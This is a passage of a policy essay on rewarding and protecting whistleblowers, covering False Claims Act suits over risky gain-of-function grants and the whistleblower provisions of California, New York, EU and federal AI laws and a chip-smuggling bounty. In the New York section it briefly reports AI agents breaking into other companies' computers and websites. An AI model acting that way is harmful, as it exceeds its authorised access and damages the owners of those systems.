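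The reward also grows as the laboratory spends more. If the technician reported the experiment after the university had drawn only $200,000, triple damages would be $600,000, and she would receive $90,000 to $150,000 with the government's help. She could earn ten times as much by waiting until the university had drawn the full $2 million. Her main reason not to wait is that a colleague might file first.

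Settlements can also be far below triple damages. Georgia Tech could have owed more than $90 million in damages and penalties over two contracts worth about $31.2 million, but it settled for $875,000. A share of 15 to 25 percent would give the two insiders between $131,000 and $219,000 to divide. If the university in the influenza case settled for the same fraction of its grant, it would pay about $56,000 and the technician would get at most $14,000. We can't infer what is typical from one settlement, but $14,000 would be very little compensation for risking a career.

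### The government can end the suit

No qui tam suit over gain-of-function research seems to have become public. One could still be under seal, and the grant terms are too new for us to infer much from their absence from past cases.

Insiders have also sued under the Act over other kinds of research. Retraction Watch's *Court challenge could chill reporting of research fraud, say whistleblower attorneys* (2026) says the Act matters to people concerned about scientific integrity. A recent suit accuses four scientific publishers of causing universities to submit false claims by charging too much to publish federally funded work. Choate's *Whistleblower Seeks FCA Recovery Against Scientific Publishers* (2026) calls the theory novel and reports that the government declined to join the suit. If courts accepted the theory, a similar argument might apply to a private partner that misled a university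 about a dangerous experiment.

The closest case so far is probably Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, though it concerned how a trial was run rather than a dangerous experiment. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, gives the history. Ventavia, a contractor that ran three trial sites, hired Jackson in September 2020. She thought the sites were breaking the trial's rules and recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling patients while it fixed the problems. About two weeks after she started, she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

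Jackson sued in January 2021, alleging among other things that Pfizer had given regulators false data. The government declined to join, so she continued alone. It later intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would impose heavy burdens on federal agencies. A judge agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on 13 November 2026.

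An insider can continue a qui tam suit without the agency, which is the suit's main advantage over an informant reward. Jackson's case shows how limited that advantage is. The government can join the suit, even years later, and then ask to dismiss it over the insider's objection, and courts refuse only in exceptional cases.

In biology, the government could use this power to stop a relator's suit over harmless tuberculosis research, much as a public agency can ignore a harmless breach. But officials could also use the power to protect research they had approved and later found embarrassing.

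Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The Act protects employees who try to stop false claims, but the trial judge found that Jackson hadn't adequately shown that she was doing this or that Ventavia knew. A technician who warned her supervisor only that an experiment was dangerous might have the same problem. She would be safer saying in writing that the work broke the terms of a federal grant, preferably after speaking to a lawyer.

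### Could the courts abolish these suits?

The technician's route also depends on qui tam suits remaining legal. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it and related companies had used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Constitution didn't allow Zafirov to bring it.

The judge reasoned that a relator exercises significant government power, much like a special prosecutor, and holds an "office of relator" that exists no matter who fills it. The President would therefore have to appoint relators as officers of the United States, and nobody had appointed Zafirov.

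The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Branch explains that an officer must hold a continuing position. A relator's role ends with her case, she gets a single payment if she wins, and nobody can replace her if she leaves. Branch compares her to a nineteenth-century surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. The Supreme Court held that he wasn't an officer, because his work was occasional.

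Chenery (2026) notes in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* that every other federal appeals court to consider the question has reached the same result. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two other objections back to the trial judge. One is that the President has too little control over relators to make sure they enforce the law faithfully. The other is that suing on the government's behalf is an executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President alone.

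Jackson's case is relevant to the complaint that relators are beyond the President's control. The more easily the government can dismiss a suit, the weaker that complaint is. But easy dismissal also makes relators less useful when officials don't want to enforce the law.

The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are constitutional. *Supreme Court upholds FCA's 'whistle while you work'* (Serebrov, 2026) reports that Eli Lilly failed in May 2026 to persuade the Court to strike them down. That doesn't seem to have settled the question, because Morrison Foerster still expected it to reach the Court in October. Two Fifth Circuit judges have urged a fresh look at it, and Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists further challenges in the Third and Fifth Circuits. In March, the Third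 Circuit heard Janssen's appeal against its $1.64 billion judgment, and it later appointed a mediator.

If relators lost in the end, the Justice Department could still sue universities itself. But the technician could no longer start the case, and she would need another law to promise her a reward.

### Research outside the Act's reach

The Act does not reach a laboratory that takes no federal money, because the laboratory makes no claims for payment. The July policy only "strongly" encourages such laboratories to adopt similar controls, and warns that failing to do so could affect future funding. In 2025 the White House asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, with proposals for any new laws the strategy required. More than a year later, the policy stated that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further legislation, and left the options to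 a working group.

A privately funded project at a university that also receives federal grants is harder to classify. The university must report dangerous work of this kind to its main federal funder every year. If it hid the project, an insider could argue that it broke a condition of its federal grants. But those grants might have paid for sound cancer research, so a court could doubt that the government had lost anything.

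The order's certification might help here, since it covers research the recipient operates or funds. But it refers to dangerous gain-of-function research "or other life-science research in foreign countries", and a court could read "in foreign countries" as limiting both kinds of research. The July policy leaves the certification out of its list, so future grants may not contain it.

Many American virologists work at public universities, and courts treat many of these universities as part of the state. This creates another gap, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private individuals can't sue a state under the False Claims Act. An insider may still be able to sue a separate company or foundation that handles a university's research, as the two Georgia Tech employees did.

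Insiders also can't sue foreign laboratories that have no American funding. But if an American university passed grant money to a banned foreign laboratory, an insider could sue the university. Her case might be one of the easier ones to prove, because the policy forbids funding life-science research in a "country of concern" however safe the experiment is. She would mainly have to show where the work took place. The government was due to publish its lists of banned institutions and individuals by 17 November 2026, which should make cases involving them clearer too.

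The policy generally doesn't ban research done only on a computer. A scientist could use a federal grant to design a more dangerous virus with an AI model without breaking the ban, as long as he didn't plan to make the virus and no banned foreign partner took part. A technician who found the design would have no false claim to report until someone proposed to build the virus with federal money.

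## Do AI laws pay people who report violations?

The influenza technician might claim a share of a misspent federal grant. An engineer at an AI company usually can't, because the company pays for its own training runs. She has to rely on AI laws, which could bar her employer from punishing her, give her a way to report violations, or pay her for reporting them.

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't pay people who report violations, and the leading federal bill in the United States wouldn't either. They differ in whom they protect and in what a company risks by breaking the rules.

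| Law or bill | Who gets protection | Channel for reports | What people can report | Who can penalise the violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly safety staff | Internal process at large developers, state hotline | Breaches of the law, or a danger of catastrophe | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Workers, through the state's general whistleblower law | Attorney general's portal | Missing safety disclosures, unreported incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
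| EU AI Act with the EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Internal channels, national authorities, the EU's AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act | European Commission, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Existing agencies, Congress, supervisors | Breaches of federal law, specific dangers, weak security | Nobody, under this bill | None |

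### California mainly protects safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report a serious incident, or ignores its own safety framework. The law doesn't forbid any training. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an engineer can't start the case herself as a qui tam relator could. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less doesn't face this penalty, even if it trains a model above the compute threshold.

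The law's new protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

SB 53 gives no new protection to an engineer who only keeps the training cluster running. An older California law still protects her if she reports a legal violation, but it may not help if the danger she has noticed is lawful. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says SB 53 fails to protect most people who work at AI companies.

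Legislators removed the bill's protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to the California Assembly's list of amendments.

A protected employee can sue over retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to the developer's decision to punish her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This could make a big difference, because employers can usually offer another reason for firing someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

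SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the informant monthly updates and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Employees can go straight to the attorney general or a federal authority.

Developers must report only fairly extreme incidents, within 15 days of discovery or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, but the 15-day rule probably wouldn't have applied, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. An employee who reported the delay to California might therefore not have been reporting a violation.

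### New York asks workers to come forward

The RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act itself banned retaliation against whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final law seems to leave protection from retaliation to New York's general whistleblower law. The change may matter little, because Sayidali and colleagues note that New York, unlike most states, doesn't limit protection to people who report illegal conduct.

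On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to tell her office about "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office has a secure portal for confidential complaints, but it doesn't offer a reward.

James can use some reports immediately. Mondaq lists the state's data-security law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and her general civil powers as possible grounds for a case. The federal act might apply if an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A few states have sued or are considering suits over AI agents that got into other people's websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

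But James asked for reports of danger as well as illegality, and she can't sue a developer merely because its training run is dangerous. The RAISE Act will let her act if the developer also fails to disclose its safety measures or report an incident. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the unit she announced on 17 November to lead this work. Its specialists should help with technical reports, which matters more to an informant than another website for submitting them.

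### Europe has the largest fines

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects these people but doesn't entitle them to any money. It covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as current employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but an informant can go straight to a public authority. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has also run an encrypted tool for anonymous reports.

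Unlike SB 53, the directive protects reports of breaches rather than of catastrophic dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who found that her company had hidden a dangerous test result could probably report this as a breach.

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, far more than California's $1 million. Private people can't sue for this fine or claim a share of it.

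### The federal bill protects more people but creates no fines

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that it would protect people who report any of the following in good faith:

- a breach of federal law in developing or using AI;
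- an inadequate response to a specific danger to public health, public safety or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology.

The informant wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, where she could win her job back, twice her lost wages, and compensation for other damage. Her employer couldn't use an employment contract to make her give up these rights.

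The federal bill is much broader than SB 53. It would protect the training engineer whom SB 53 leaves out, and the danger wouldn't have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better because it is broader, and that it still protects employers' legitimate interests, such as trade secrets. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also supports passing the bill, ideally with changes to bring it closer to best practice.

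The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. But a July vote to start debating the defence bill failed in the Senate despite a 50 to 46 majority in favour (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

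Other federal legislation could provide the fines. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June, would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from the largest developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would also protect whistleblowers.

Jay Obernolte and his co-authors have since split up the draft and put its safety rules in a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, so the two states' penalties might not last long.

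Some employees of AI companies can already earn a reward under older laws. An engineer could report her company to the SEC if it misled investors, or bring a False Claims Act suit if it defrauded the government. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI. But these laws pay for exposing fraud, so the engineer would earn nothing for reporting a reckless training run that her company had described honestly.

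### A bounty on smuggled chips

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is the closest thing in Congress to an AI bounty. It would let the Commerce Department reward people who report violations of U.S. export restrictions on the most advanced AI chips. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and the law firm website whistleblower.law has since described it as pending in the House.

An informant could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine the department collects. She would have to volunteer original information under penalty of perjury. She wouldn't have to be American, which is sensible because much of the evidence will be abroad. She could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, but the department could require her name before paying her.

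The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It could refuse further reports from anyone who repeatedly sent ones that weren't credible. Such a rule might have helped the SEC when two people were sending it more than half its tips.

The reward would also cover attempts and conspiracies, so an informant could earn it before the chips left the country. This is useful because the violation is hard to undo. According to Lawfare, the research firm TechInsights found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made a chip for the Chinese technology company Huawei. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the American authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China.

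Under the bill, an analyst could have had good reason to go to the Commerce Department first, because "original information" includes a person's own analysis as well as inside knowledge. TSMC's staff might have known about the order much earlier.

The bill has some weaknesses:

- The department "may" pay an award. The 10 percent minimum seems to apply only if it chooses to pay, so an informant would face the same uncertainty as a sailor who reports illegal dumping.
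- Only fines count towards the award. The department could also seize smuggled chips after a tip, but the informant wouldn't get a share of their value.
- Staff who conduct compliance checks or internal audits generally can't claim until 120 days after they report the problem internally. They can claim sooner to prevent serious financial harm or if the company is obstructing an investigation. The bill makes no similar exception for harm to national security, which is odd because national security is its main purpose.

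Unlike the Justice Department's programme for fraud, the bill doesn't expressly exclude people who took part in the violation, such as a shipper who falsified the paperwork.

The bill wouldn't make any AI research illegal, so a developer that bought its chips lawfully could train any model it liked. But the bounty could help limit who has enough chips for a large training run, particularly in countries where American inspectors can't visit the data centres.

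California has considered a similar reward for privacy violations. Mondaq reports that Assembly Bill 2021, as introduced in February 2026, would pay informants 15 to 33 percent of the fine or settlement. They would report to the state's privacy agency under penalty of perjury, with a lawyer representing them. An AI company's employee could earn a reward for reporting that it mishandled customers' data, but not for reporting that it lied about catastrophic risk.

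### What would a share of the fine be worth?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. His case gives a rough idea of how much an AI researcher might have at stake, though others may have much more or much less.

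If California added an SEC-style reward to SB 53, the largest reward would be 30 percent of the $1 million maximum penalty, or $300,000. This is 15 percent of the equity Kokotajlo risked. Under the original $10 million limit, the largest reward would have been $3 million. An exact copy of the SEC's programme would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

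Now suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in equity and $1 million in pay if she reports her employer. She has a 50 percent chance of winning a 30 percent share. To break even on average, she needs a fine of

$3 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.3) = $20 million.

The next table shows rewards equal to 10 to 30 percent of each law's maximum penalty. The rewards for the AI laws are hypothetical because those laws don't offer this share. For export violations, the table uses the current maximum administrative fine for a large shipment, which is twice the value of the transaction.

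| Law or draft | Example of a maximum penalty | 10 to 30 percent share | What a $20 million fine would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million for one violation | $100,000–300,000 | 20 violations |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a later violation | $300,000–900,000 | 8 violations |
| EU AI Act | €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover | €30–90 million | One violation by a developer with about $670 million in turnover |
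| Great American AI Act, June draft | $30 million for 30 days | $3–9 million | 20 days |
| Export controls | $200 million for smuggling $100 million of chips | $20–60 million | Smuggling $10 million of chips |

The state penalties are too small to fund a useful reward unless a developer breaks the law many times. Even then, the engineer would probably get less than the table shows, because agencies often settle for far less than the maximum penalty.

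Rewards paid as a share of the fine work much better when fines grow with the company or the violation. Penalties in the early draft of New York's RAISE Act could reach 5 to 15 percent of the cost of the computing. For a $200 million training run, the fine could have reached $30 million, and a 30 percent share for the person who reported the violation would be $9 million.

For someone who loses her job, good protection could be worth more than a share of a small fine. Suppose the engineer earns $500,000 a year and spends two years out of work. If she won her case under the federal whistleblower bill, a court could order her employer to pay double her lost wages, or $2 million. That is almost seven times the largest share she could get from one SB 53 violation.

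### Should AI laws pay as well as protect?

The main argument for protection without payment is that many AI risks come from legal activity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. LawAI quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections are "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". A bounty paid from fines wouldn't cover those risks either, because legal activity isn't fined.

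Coons, who supports the federal bill, makes a broader case for protection. He worries that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). That seems right, but it is also a reason to pay for the information.

Luskin explains that the federal bill has no rewards because Congress typically offers them only when it passes standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the same explanation in almost identical words. This is a good reason not to attach a bounty to a bill that contains no fines, but it isn't an objection to paying people once fines exist. California already has AI standards with penalties, and New York will soon.

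Most of the current support for rewards concerns chips. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, argues in its *Issue Brief* that the Commerce Department struggles to enforce its export controls and that a reward programme would probably pay for itself through new fines. It points to the SEC's programme, which has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Beri and Baker would go further by offering a similar share to people who report violations of AI rules in general.

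The chip bill's progress suggests that rewards are politically possible. The Senate has passed this bill, which would pay people who report smuggled chips, while a bill that would protect but not pay people who report dangerous AI models is still pending. Chip smuggling is an easier case in some ways, because it is already illegal and the fines can be large. AI companies also have less reason to oppose the chip bill if the offenders are mostly smugglers and foreign buyers.

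A reward law would need to stop companies from making employees sign away their rewards. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required workers to give up their right to compensation for reporting violations. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The federal whistleblower bill would prevent employers from using contracts to remove its protections, but the chip bill has no similar clause for its rewards.

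States could start by paying people who report concealed incidents, false safety statements and missing documents, all of which are already violations. They would need to raise their penalties first, and they would still need to protect employees who report dangers that no law forbids.
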